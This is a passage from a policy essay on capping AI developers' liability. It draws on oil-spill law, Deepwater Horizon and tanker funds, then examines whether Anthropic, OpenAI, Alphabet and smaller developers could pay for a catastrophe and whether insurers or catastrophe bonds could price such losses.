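Above the cap, the Act works rather like negligence law, with the government's safety rules as part of the standard of care. It gives a rich company a strong reason to follow those rules and little reason to go beyond them. But a company worth $200m would save at most $32,000 a year by keeping the $167.8m cap, since it couldn't pay much more than that anyway.

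The Act also lets states impose their own liability for spills, and some set no limit. A company can therefore owe more than the federal cap.

### The trust fund

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for federal clean-up work straight away. It also pays for losses that the responsible party does not cover, including losses above that party's cap. Victims normally have to claim from the responsible party first. A company that has paid more than its cap can claim the difference from the fund. The government can recover the fund's spending from a company that is liable for it.

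Most of the money in the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has come from a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products. Congress set the tax at 5 cents a barrel in 1990, let it lapse at the end of 1994, revived it in 2006 and later raised it to 9 cents. The fund grew from $485m in 2006 to $9.6bn in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The tax expired again on December 31, 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). By then, interest on the balance, $362m in fiscal 2024, already exceeded the fund's recent spending.

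The fund can spend at most $1.5bn on any one spill, up from $1bn before Congress raised the limit in the defence act for fiscal 2023. The limit stops one disaster from emptying the fund, but it could also leave about $8bn unspent while most victims of a $50bn spill by a bankrupt company went unpaid.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil escaped for about twelve weeks. The cap on damages from the well was still $75m.

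BP did not use the $75 million cap. Claims Journal's *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability* (2010) reported that the company set up a $20bn compensation fund, 267 times the cap, under pressure from the Obama administration. In its October court filing, BP (2010) formally waived the cap but denied gross negligence. It added that three other responsible parties, the rig company Transocean and BP's partners Anadarko and MOEX, had not expressly waived theirs.

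In 2015 BP settled with the federal government, five Gulf states and more than 400 local governments. The deal included a $5.5bn civil penalty and brought the company's total bill to $53.8bn, according to Fortune's *BP to pay $18 billion to settle all federal, state claims* (2015). BP (2016) later put the total at $61.6bn before tax and $44.0bn after it, so lower tax bills offset $17.6bn of the cost. The total includes clean-up costs and penalties, to which the $75m cap never applied.

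BP might well have lost the cap even if it had not waived it. In September 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent under the Clean Water Act, and the Oil Pollution Act uses the same term for conduct that removes the cap. But the ruling came more than four years after the explosion. Without the waiver, fishermen and hotel owners might have waited that long to learn whether BP owed them anything beyond their share of $75m.

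The Deepwater Horizon spill is weaker evidence about deterrence, because nobody outside BP knows what its managers expected to pay before the blowout. The cap may have made them less careful if they expected it to apply, but if they didn't, the prospect of an enormous bill failed to prevent the accident.

In January 2011 the co-chairs of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill testified that industry had no proven way to stop a deep-water leak quickly once the well's main safety valves had failed. They also said, in testimony published by the House Natural Resources Committee, that clean-up technology had improved only slightly since 1990. Although a liability cap should in theory discourage investment in limiting damage, clean-up liability had no cap, so oil companies already had a strong financial reason to prepare for a long leak. Uncapped liability is evidently not enough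 when companies think a disaster is too unlikely to plan for. After the spill, four large oil companies founded a business to supply containment equipment.

### If the company had been small

The co-chairs thought that a company with less capital could probably not have paid for a multi-billion-dollar compensation fund or for restoring the Gulf. Suppose one company is responsible for a blowout that needs $15bn of clean-up and does $20bn of damage. The table shows who would have paid under the federal rules of 2010.

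| Company | Company pays | Trust fund pays | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rich, waives or loses the cap | $35bn | nothing | nothing |
| Very rich, keeps the cap | $15.1bn | $1bn | $18.9bn |
| Worth $2bn, with or without the cap | $2bn | $1bn | $32bn |

The cap makes no difference to the $2bn company, because the clean-up alone would bankrupt it. Raising or abolishing the cap would change only how the company's creditors divided its $2bn. Larger insurance requirements would help the victims more. But the law never requires an offshore operator to prove it can pay more than $150m, which is less than 1% of the loss in this example.

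Congress considered abolishing or greatly raising the cap after the spill. Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey proposed a cap of $10bn, and Republican senators twice blocked attempts to pass his bill quickly in May 2010. Opponents argued that only the largest oil companies could get insurance for that much, so smaller drillers would have to leave the Gulf. In July the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill that would have removed the cap on offshore damages, but the Senate never passed it.

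The opponents had a point about small drillers, but if a driller can't find insurance for the damage it might do, keeping it in business means other people carry the risk. The case for keeping it anyway would have to rest on benefits it brings to others, like the wider benefits of AI in Trout's argument for a cap.

### Did the Act reduce spills?

Large tanker spills have become much rarer, but most of the decline came before the Act was passed in 1990, and the later decline also took place in countries where the Act does not apply. According to ITOPF, an organisation that tanker owners fund to advise on spills, spills of more than 700 tonnes averaged about 25 a year worldwide in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s, eight in the 1990s and three in the 2000s.

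Besides setting new liability rules, the Act required new tankers to have double hulls, phased out single-hull ships by 2015, and made ships and facilities plan for spills. A simple comparison of spills before and after 1990 therefore can't separate the effect of liability from that of the hull rule. Tankers in other countries are a poor comparison group because an international convention began to require double hulls a few years later.

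Researchers have had more success measuring the effect of double hulls. *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) compared the oil lost in accidents involving double-hull and single-hull vessels, allowing for other differences between the accidents. It estimated that a double hull reduces the average spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. These are large reductions, and the double-hull rule applies whether or not the owner could pay for a spill. The study does not measure whether the threat of liability made crews more careful, which would show up mainly as fewer accidents.

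A more promising test of liability came in July 2006, when Congress raised the cap for large tankers from $1,200 a ton to $3,000 for single hulls and $1,900 for double hulls. If liability does much to prevent accidents, they should have fallen most for the ships whose caps rose most. But owners were already retiring single-hull ships under the 1990 timetable, and large spills had become so rare that a real improvement could easily be mistaken for chance. Insurers' inspection records or minor accidents would give researchers more data, though neither reliably predicts disasters.

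The evidence is thus good that the double-hull rule reduced spills, and thin on whether the liability rules did.

### The international tanker funds

Most other seafaring countries use a separate system, which the United States has declined to join. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a tanker's registered owner is strictly liable up to a cap that rises with the ship's size, to roughly $120m for the largest. Owners of ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must carry insurance. Victims generally can't sue the crew, the pilot or the company that chartered the ship. An international fund raises the available compensation to about $275m, and a supplementary fund raises it to about $1bn in the countries that have joined.

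This cap is much harder to break than the American one. It breaks only if the owner meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly, knowing that such damage would probably result. Breaching a safety rule is not enough. The strict test makes the insurer's exposure more predictable and encourages quick payment, but it also protects careless owners.

Even so, courts may take many years to settle whether a cap applies. The tanker Prestige broke up off Spain in November 2002 and did far more damage than the €171.5m then available under the conventions could cover. A Spanish court acquitted the captain of environmental crime in 2013, but in 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted him and held the ship's insurer liable up to the policy's $1bn limit. The insurer then fought the claim in English courts.

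Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the funds. They pay the same rate per tonne even if they hire only the best tankers.

### Who decides that an AI developer has lost its cap

A breakable cap would answer part of the objection to capping AI liability. In the earlier example of a $500bn catastrophe, a developer able to pay in full spends $19m a year on care under a $20bn cap and $99m without one. If it expected a one-in-four chance that a court would lift the cap, it would act as if it had $140bn at stake and spend $52m. A breakable cap would not change how much an uninsured developer with $5bn spends on care.

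The conditions for losing the cap would be harder to write for AI. The Oil Pollution Act can refer to federal safety rules for drilling and shipping, but federal law has no comparable rules for training and running AI models. If developers instead lost the cap by breaking their own published safety plans, as some bills would allow, they would have a reason to promise little. A gross negligence test needs no such rules, but it brings back the slow argument over fault that strict liability should avoid. It also gives developers a reason not to write down the dangers they discover, a concern Ramakrishnan raises about negligence suits.

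Lawmakers could not simply copy the clause about agents and contractors either. An oil company loses its cap when a contractor breaks a safety rule. For AI, lawmakers would have to decide whether a developer loses its cap when a business that uses its model removes a safeguard. The clause would also have to cover cases where a model does something that would be wilful misconduct if a person did it, although nobody at the company intended it.

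The Coast Guard office that manages the trust fund says a company's liability limit often becomes clear only long after the response to a spill. One remedy for AI would be to let a regulator make a provisional decision on the limit within weeks, require the developer to pay claims on that basis, and leave the final ruling to the courts. The regulator would need access to the developer's records and some independence from the White House. BP paid early because the administration pressed it to, and because it had the money and a large American business to protect. Leading AI companies also depend on federal goodwill, but an administration that wanted them to succeed might not press them to pay.

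### A levy that does not reward safety

A company that sold a million barrels of taxable oil a day would have paid about $33m a year into the trust fund at 9 cents a barrel. It would have paid the same amount if it had halved its risk of a blowout. The fund helps victims and pays for a fast response, but its tax gives no company a reason to be safer than its competitors. A levy on AI developers' computing or revenue would have the same defect.

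A flat levy need not weaken deterrence if the government can recover the fund's payments from whoever did the damage. The Act allows this, but only up to the company's liability cap, unless the company loses the cap's protection. An AI fund that paid victims at once and then recovered the full amount from the developer would leave a solvent developer's incentive to prevent harm nearly unchanged.

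An advance levy also gives companies little reason to police each other. American reactor owners must help pay when any of them has an accident, but an oil company's tax bill stays the same when a rival spills oil, unless Congress changes the rate. This may partly explain why the oil industry had no inspection body like the nuclear industry's in 2010, though it was the Three Mile Island accident that led reactor owners to found theirs. The commission's co-chairs urged oil companies to create one and to keep it separate from their lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

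Lawmakers must also match the levy to the risks the fund covers. Tax authorities decided in 2011 that crude oil from oil sands was exempt from the per-barrel tax, yet the fund still pays to clean up spills of it. An AI fund financed by a levy on large training runs would have the same gap if it also paid for disasters involving smaller models.

Such funds grow slowly. The oil fund took 18 years to add about $9bn, even with interest and penalties from Deepwater Horizon. At that rate, a fund for a $100bn AI catastrophe would take about two centuries to fill.

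## Whether AI companies could pay for a catastrophe

Without a large public fund, victims of an AI catastrophe could collect only from the developer, its insurers and perhaps the businesses that used its model. A cap would reduce what the developer has to lose only if it were set below what the developer could pay.

### Anthropic's money

Anthropic published its accounts before listing its shares on November 19, 2026. The stock market valued it at roughly $1.75tn at the end of that day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is almost nine times the $200bn cap Trout has suggested.

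Victims could not collect $1.75tn. A company's market value is investors' estimate of its future profits, and a disaster would lower it just when victims needed the money. BP's shares lost about half their value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading without any accident, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). That drop erased about $150bn. Anthropic could try to raise cash by selling new shares, but its record sale in November raised only $119.5bn, even though investors were eager to buy.

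Cash is a better starting point for estimating what Anthropic could pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus, puts the company's money on hand at $131bn. Adding all the proceeds from the November share sale gives about $250bn. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. Anthropic also has a bank credit line, but banks might refuse to lend under it after a disaster.

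Much of this money is already committed to other spending. *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $900.9bn to computing and infrastructure through 2045, with $70.7bn due within 12 months. Radar Digital puts the amount due by the end of 2030 at $451.6bn, and notes that Anthropic could end contracts worth about $186bn or avoid them if certain conditions are not met. BP took five years to reach its main settlement. If Anthropic's customers left and its victims had to wait that long, payments to suppliers could use up all the cash before the victims were paid.

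### Who collects first

If a catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, secured lenders, who have a legal claim on particular assets, would collect from those assets first. Victims would share the rest with suppliers and other ordinary creditors in proportion to their claims. Suppose the company had $250bn in assets and owed $10bn to secured lenders. Suppose also that victims claimed $500bn, and computing suppliers claimed $200bn after finding other customers for some of the capacity. Victims would receive five sevenths of the remaining $240bn, about $171bn, or 34 cents for each dollar claimed.

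Victims would receive more if the business survived. When the asbestos maker Johns-Manville went bankrupt in the 1980s, a trust for its victims ended up with most of the company's shares. If Anthropic's business were still worth $300bn apart from its cash, a similar plan would raise the victims' total to about $386bn. A government ban on its models could reduce that $300bn to almost nothing.

A cap would shrink the victims' share of a bankrupt company's assets. Under a $200bn cap, their claim would be the same size as the suppliers', so they would get $120bn of the $240bn instead of $171bn, and the suppliers would get the $51bn difference.

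Anthropic would have few machines to sell, because it rents most of its computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending was only $482m in the first half of 2026. Under a $63bn plan announced in October, Anthropic will lease Broadcom chips from a new company created to own them, according to *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (EconoTimes, 2026). The plan is meant to raise money, but because Anthropic will not own the chips, victims of a catastrophe probably could not seize them.

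Lenders may also demand more protection if they doubt that Anthropic can repay them. The rating agency KBRA has graded the company BB+, one step below investment grade, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). Managers of large bond funds expect the three main agencies to reach a similar view. Anthropic's credit line includes guarantees and restrictions that may end only if two of those three agencies rate the company investment grade. If the company pledges an asset to a lender, victims cannot reach that asset until the lender has been repaid.

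### What the owners could lose

A company's market value is a better guide to how much its owners fear a disaster than to how much compensation victims would get. Suppose a $500bn catastrophe would halve the value of a $1.75tn company even if nobody sued. Its owners would lose $875bn, more than the harm to the public. If care reduced risk as in the earlier example, the company would spend $165m a year on care with full liability and $146m under a $200bn cap. The cap would cut care by 12%, compared with 37% if damages were the company's only loss.

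This makes a high cap look less harmful, but only if customers would leave. They might stay if rival models had the same weakness, or if investigators took years to trace the harm to one developer. The people in charge may also not be thinking mainly about the share price. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial interest in the company generally have the power to elect most of the board, and the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a share that pays them nothing. That structure might make the company more careful than a profit-maximizing one, but it makes the effect of any financial penalty harder to predict.

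### OpenAI, Google and smaller developers

OpenAI had no debt in June 2026 and was spending only $46m a quarter on capital equipment, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Having no debt helps victims, since no lender would rank ahead of them in a bankruptcy. But the low spending suggests that OpenAI rents most of its computing, and long rental contracts create bankruptcy claims even when they do not count as debt.

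Google's parent company, Alphabet, is much better able to pay. Its annual report for 2024 shows net assets of $325bn and an annual profit of $100bn. It could have paid $200bn from two years of profits at that level, and it owns large data centres that a court could order it to sell. A $200bn cap would have protected more than $100bn of its net assets, before counting future profits.

Smaller developers have far less money. Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, raised €1.7bn (about $2bn) in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7bn. A $20bn cap would be ten times what it raised in that round.

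Insurance adds little to these amounts. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for new risks from AI, though one of the newspaper's sources put it much lower. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5bn copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic has also promised some parties unlimited reimbursement for their losses, so after a disaster they could compete with the victims for its money.

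Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have a legal reason to list every danger in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over omitted risks. So although the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, it does give good reason to think Anthropic does not expect insurance to pay for one.

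### How large the harm could be

The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7m for 2024. Other agencies use somewhat different figures, and earlier examples used a round $10m. At $13.7m each, 100 deaths are about $1.4bn of harm, 100,000 deaths about $1.4tn, and one million deaths $13.7tn, nearly half of what the American economy produces in a year.

The suggested caps would compensate for very different numbers of deaths. The European Parliament's 2020 ceiling of €2m for death and injury was about a sixth of the value of one life. OpenAI's reported $300m of cover equals the value of 22 lives, a $20bn cap about 1,460, and a $200bn cap about 14,600.

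Courts would award less than these values, because relatives can sue only for their own losses. If awards averaged $3m a death, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would lead to $300bn in damages, and a developer with $250bn could pay most of that. But the full $300bn would cover only 22% of the harm. The law on damages for death can therefore leave out more of the harm than a high cap does, even when the developer pays every judgment in full.

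### Arranging to be unable to pay

Companies in other hazardous industries appear to have changed their structure to avoid liability. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied small companies in American industries between 1967 and 1980, measuring danger by workers' exposure to cancer-causing substances. They concluded that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%.

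That is a large effect, though Ringleb and Wiggins inferred the motive from the pattern across industries. Cancer also suited the strategy unusually well, because it appears decades after exposure, when a small company may no longer exist. Anna Alberini and David Austin, in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), compared toxic spills in American states with and without strict liability for polluters. They found signs that risky work had shifted towards smaller firms in the strict-liability states, although state-level data cannot show that the shift was deliberate.

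An AI company could try something similar by putting a dangerous product in a subsidiary with little money. This would be harder for training a frontier model, which costs billions, because suppliers would insist that the parent guarantee the subsidiary's computing contracts. People whom the model might injure sign no contract, so they cannot ask for a guarantee. A subsidiary that only runs the finished model needs much less money, and it could sell the riskiest services, such as agents that control equipment, while the parent kept the profitable ones. Courts sometimes make a parent pay when it has abused the separation between the companies, but victims cannot count on it.

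Publishing a model's weights could have the same effect without a subsidiary. Weil thinks courts might hold the original developer liable even if someone else had modified the model. Victims would still recover little if the developer were a start-up that had spent its money on training, or a small non-profit that a richer company had paid to publish the model. A published model also cannot be recalled, so it may cause harm years after the developer has closed. A duty to insure would therefore have to apply before publication, and the policy would have to last long afterwards.

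It is even harder to make foreign developers pay. Weil notes that a company that moved abroad to escape strict liability would still be liable for harm to people in countries that kept the rule, but those countries' courts might be unable to enforce judgments against a company with few assets there. He proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. These might not help against a state-run developer, since governments are often immune from lawsuits and their officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. A country could require insurance to sell access to a model, but that would not stop people from downloading a foreign model's published weights. People harmed by such a model would probably have to sue the local business that used it.

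### The effect of a cap at different sizes of harm

The table compares a developer that has $1bn with one that has $250bn, roughly Anthropic's cash after its listing. It values each death at $13.7m and combines payments by the developer and its insurer. For simplicity, it assumes that the whole harm is recoverable and that no other creditors compete with the victims.

| Deaths and total harm | $1bn, no cap or insurance | $1bn, with a $20bn insured cap | $250bn, no cap | $250bn, with a $20bn cap | $250bn, with a $200bn cap |
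|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ($1.4bn) | $1bn | $1.4bn | $1.4bn | $1.4bn | $1.4bn |
| 10,000 ($137bn) | $1bn | $20bn | $137bn | $20bn | $137bn |
| 100,000 ($1.4tn) | $1bn | $20bn | $250bn | $20bn | $200bn |
| 1,000,000 ($13.7tn) | $1bn | $20bn | $250bn | $20bn | $200bn |

For harm below $20bn, neither cap affects the rich developer. Compulsory insurance still matters for the poor developer, because it could not pay damages for even 100 deaths.

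When the harm is between $20bn and $200bn, a $20bn cap would greatly reduce what the rich developer pays. After a disaster that killed 10,000 people, the developer would pay 15% of the harm instead of all of it. A $200bn cap would not reduce the payment for harm in this range.

Above $200bn, the higher cap also reduces what rich developers pay. It would protect only about $50bn of Anthropic's cash, which would reduce spending on care from about $70m to $62m a year in the earlier example of a $500bn catastrophe. It would protect much more of Alphabet's assets, and more of Anthropic's too if the business kept its value after the disaster.

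When the harm runs to trillions of dollars, no cap or insurance policy of this size would make a developer pay for much of it. After a million deaths, the rich developer would pay less than 2% of the harm with or without a cap. Compulsory insurance can still make the poor developer much more careful. In the $500bn example, $20bn of insurance would raise its spending on care from about $3.5m to $19m a year and cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.45% to 0.1%, provided the insurer could see what precautions the developer took.

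A developer's cash can also grow past a liability cap within months. A $100bn cap would probably have exceeded all of Anthropic's cash before a $65bn funding round in late May 2026, but would have been less than half of it by the end of November. If Congress set a cap higher than developers' cash, the cap could therefore be protecting some of their money by the time the law took effect.

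## Whether insurers can price catastrophic AI losses

Compulsory insurance makes a developer more careful only if the premium rises with the danger the developer creates. Insurers would find it difficult to set such a premium for catastrophic AI losses because they have no past claims from which to estimate the risk. Holding enough capital to pay would also be difficult, because one failure could produce thousands of claims at once.

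### How an insurer sets a premium

The largest part of an ordinary premium is the expected loss. The insurer adds its expenses and a charge for capital, the money it holds in case claims turn out higher than expected. Investors who supply that capital could lose it, so they want a better return than safe bonds pay.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1m claim, so it expects to pay $10m a year. Regulators typically make insurers hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and this insurer's investors want an extra 8% a year on their capital.

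If the losses are independent, the insurer will receive more than 19 claims in less than one year in 200, so $19m is enough. Premiums supply the expected $10m, and investors supply the other $9m at a cost of $720,000 a year.

Now suppose one cause triggers all the losses, so everybody claims in one year out of 100 and nobody claims in the others. Expected claims are still $10m a year, but the insurer needs $1bn to meet the same standard. The $990m above expected claims is capital, which costs $79.2m a year.

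| Cost per policy | Independent losses | All losses together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expenses | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Charge for capital | $720 | $79,200 |
| Premium | $13,720 | $92,200 |

Few customers would pay $92,200 a year to cover a 1% chance of losing $1m. Selling more policies reduces the capital needed per policy if losses are independent. In that case, doubling the number of policies to 2,000 raises the total capital needed to about $12m, which is a third less per policy. If all the losses happen together, doubling the number of policies doubles the capital needed, so the capital per policy stays the same.

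In a comment to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that cyber insurers must hold more capital for each dollar of cover because most companies use the same few operating systems and cloud services. It adds that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, cannot spread the risk either, because all their clients have customers who depend on the same technology.

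Most real portfolios lie between the two extremes. Suppose three AI providers each serve 270 of the 1,000 policyholders, and each provider has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of a failure that leads all its customers to claim $1m, on top of the ordinary claims. This adds only $810,000 a year to expected claims, but one failure would cost $270m. Such a failure would happen about once in 330 years, so the insurer could meet the 1-in-200 standard with about $20m and still go bankrupt when its customers most needed cover.

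An insurer, like an AI developer, can be judgment-proof. If it does not have to hold capital for the rarest disasters, competition will push it to leave the cost of that capital out of its prices. A law that made developers insure against catastrophes would have to set a much stricter capital standard for their insurers.

### Exclusions and specialist cover

Most business policies neither promise to cover AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, according to Trout and colleagues. A business that lets an AI agent handle its payments may therefore pay the same premium as before, and its insurer may have to cover losses it never priced.

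Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. On January 1, 2026, optional clauses excluding generative AI from general liability insurance took effect. This insurance pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. The clauses came from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

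Approval allows insurers to use an exclusion but does not require them to. AIG has permission but no current plans to use it. The effect could still be wide, because the office's forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies. Some insurers have gone further than the standard wording. W. R. Berkley's clause excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of a mere accusation in a lawsuit. In July 2026 the office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

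An exclusion gives a business a reason to be careful, because the business keeps the loss. But it provides no estimate of the risk.

Specialist insurers quote prices for AI risks. PYMNTS reports limits from $2m to $50m and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Armilla, a start-up that works with the Lloyd's market, offers up to $25m per customer, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers up to $50m. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold a narrower product that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. The largest of these limits is a fortieth of the $2bn that Trout would require of a leading developer.

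The limits are low partly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several kinds of model, which tend to fail in different ways, and that most companies building on these models keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps in an outage, but it is much less useful once a model has sent the wrong payments or leaked data. For now, insurers limit their exposure by keeping policies small and excluding large failures at the model providers.

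### Which risks the market accepts

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May 2026. It found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers offered cover in 53% of these, were silent in 27% and excluded the threat in 20%. The 53% figure is an upper limit, because the paper counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, regardless of the contract's terms.

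Insurers most readily cover familiar losses, such as copyright infringement, leaks of private data and "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. The number of products covering a risk does not closely follow the number of reported incidents. In a companion study of 3,054 such incidents, the same group found none caused by model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, although seven products covered it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

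No product in the survey covered the combined losses from a failure at a major model provider. Leung and colleagues tested this risk against six conditions for insurability. They found that it is random enough to insure and that insurers can partly estimate its probability from the providers' own incident reports. But it fails the test because the losses are not independent, the total has no clear limit, and few customers could afford a premium that covered the worst case.

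CSIS argues instead that the main problem is insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI. That is probably right for ordinary losses, since better information would let an insurer charge careless customers more. It would help much less with correlated losses. In the earlier example, the premium was $92,200 even though everyone knew the chance of loss was exactly 1%.

### Prices without past claims

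Past claims would be an unreliable guide to AI risk even if insurers had more of them. Reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of the most capable models grew about 4.5-fold a year. Trout and colleagues therefore estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period, though they warn that the data are noisy. The largest losses grew over the same years. A false statement by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812 in 2024, and Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5bn in 2025.

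Trout and colleagues would base prices on tests of each system. Their formula multiplies the average cost of an error by its probability and by the amount of use. It adjusts the result for the system's safeguards, its industry and the risk of correlated losses, and divides by one minus the insurer's profit margin.

Suppose an AI agent makes five errors in 100,000 simulated tasks, and each error costs $2,000 on average. A business that uses the agent for a million tasks a year should expect 50 errors and $100,000 of losses. The insurer might multiply that figure by 1.2 because the customer is a bank, by 0.9 for good safeguards and by 1.25 for correlated losses. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $150,000. The premium would be lower for a safer agent, and insurers could repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

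The factor of 1.25 accounts for nearly all the catastrophic risk in this calculation, and it is a guess that tests cannot easily replace. To be 95% confident that an agent doing a million tasks a year has less than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, testers would need to run about 30 billion tasks without one. Testers can also try to make a system fail, which shows some of the worst things it can do but cannot rule out others.

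Insurers may not be able to run such tests on the most dangerous models. CSIS reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that developers' restrictions on access left the market to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from their classified tests.

Scenarios are better suited to estimating the size of a disaster. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying a yearly exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers calculate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and disable a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers estimated losses of more than $240bn for an earlier scenario involving nuclear plants. The whole terrorism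 programme costs the government only $4m to $7m a year to run.

These calculations show which insurers could not pay and where losses would accumulate, but setting a premium also requires a probability. If the $240bn disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $240m a year, while at 1 in 100,000 it is $2.4m. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to keep fears about AI in proportion. Underwriting could do that for the size of the damage, but the exercise they describe would not establish how likely the damage is.

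The remaining option is expert judgment, either from an underwriter or from a panel like the one Trout would survey to set a government fee. Trout and colleagues are encouraged by the history of nuclear insurance. Early insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, and a later study found that this was roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated 1 in 20,000.

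Nuclear insurers have succeeded with a more common kind of event than an AI catastrophe. With about 95 reactors, a 1-in-400 yearly chance per reactor means about one incident every four years, so experience can correct a bad estimate within a few decades. If five AI developers each had a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the first would be expected after about 200 years, so an underwriter could be wrong by a factor of ten for a whole career without finding out.

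### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds let insurers raise money from investors instead of holding it themselves. Suppose a sponsor, which could be an insurer or an AI developer, wants $100m of cover for three years. Investors put $100m into a trust, which keeps it in safe assets as collateral. They receive a coupon made up of the interest on those assets and perhaps $10m a year from the sponsor. If a defined disaster, the trigger, happens within the three years, the trust pays the $100m to the sponsor for claims. Otherwise the investors get it back.

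Bond investors put up the money at the start, so there is no risk that they will default. However, this ties up a lot of capital. The insurer with 1,000 independent policies backed $1bn of promises with $19m, whereas bonds would need the full $1bn. Trout and colleagues estimate that bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. But when losses all strike together, the insurer also needs $1bn, so bonds are at much less of a disadvantage.

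The trigger is harder to design. A bond can pay according to the sponsor's own losses, the losses of the whole insurance industry, or a physical measurement such as the strength of an earthquake. Paying for the sponsor's own losses matches its needs but gives it less reason to limit those losses. A physical measurement is quick and hard to manipulate, but the sponsor may suffer heavy losses in an event that falls just short of the trigger, a mismatch known as basis risk. *Pricing Multi-event Triggered Catastrophe Bonds Based on Copula-POT Model* (2023) recommends combining industry losses with physical measurements to reduce both problems.

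AI has no accepted measure comparable to earthquake magnitude. Leung and colleagues note that an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not match insured losses closely. A model could also do great harm while appearing to work normally. A trigger based on court awards would match the harm better, but lawsuits can take many years, and the investors' money might have to stay in the trust until they end.

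Reti and Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, name hedge funds and specialist insurance funds as the likely buyers, because they can analyse unlikely events and want high yields. Some supporters hope that trading would also reveal the probability of a disaster. Investors who thought the danger was greater than the price implied would sell, and the lower price would give everyone a new estimate.

Reti and Weil's figures show how hard it would be to infer the chance of a disaster from the price of cover alone. Developers would pay about $50m a year in total for $350m to $500m of cover, so investors would receive 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If investors only wanted to break even, that would imply a disaster every seven to ten years. More probably, most of the payment would be a reward for accepting a risk that nobody understands. If investors wanted ten times their expected loss, a 10% payment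 would imply a 1% yearly chance of disaster, and if they wanted a hundred times, it would imply a 0.1% chance.

Changes in price could be more useful. If the payment investors demanded from one developer rose from 10% to 15% while its rivals' stayed the same, regulators would have a good reason to ask why.

Investors would probably demand a higher return on bonds covering AI disasters than on other catastrophe bonds. They like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane has little effect on the rest of their savings. But an AI disaster that wiped out the AI bonds would probably also hit their shares, because AI companies have produced about three quarters of the return on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

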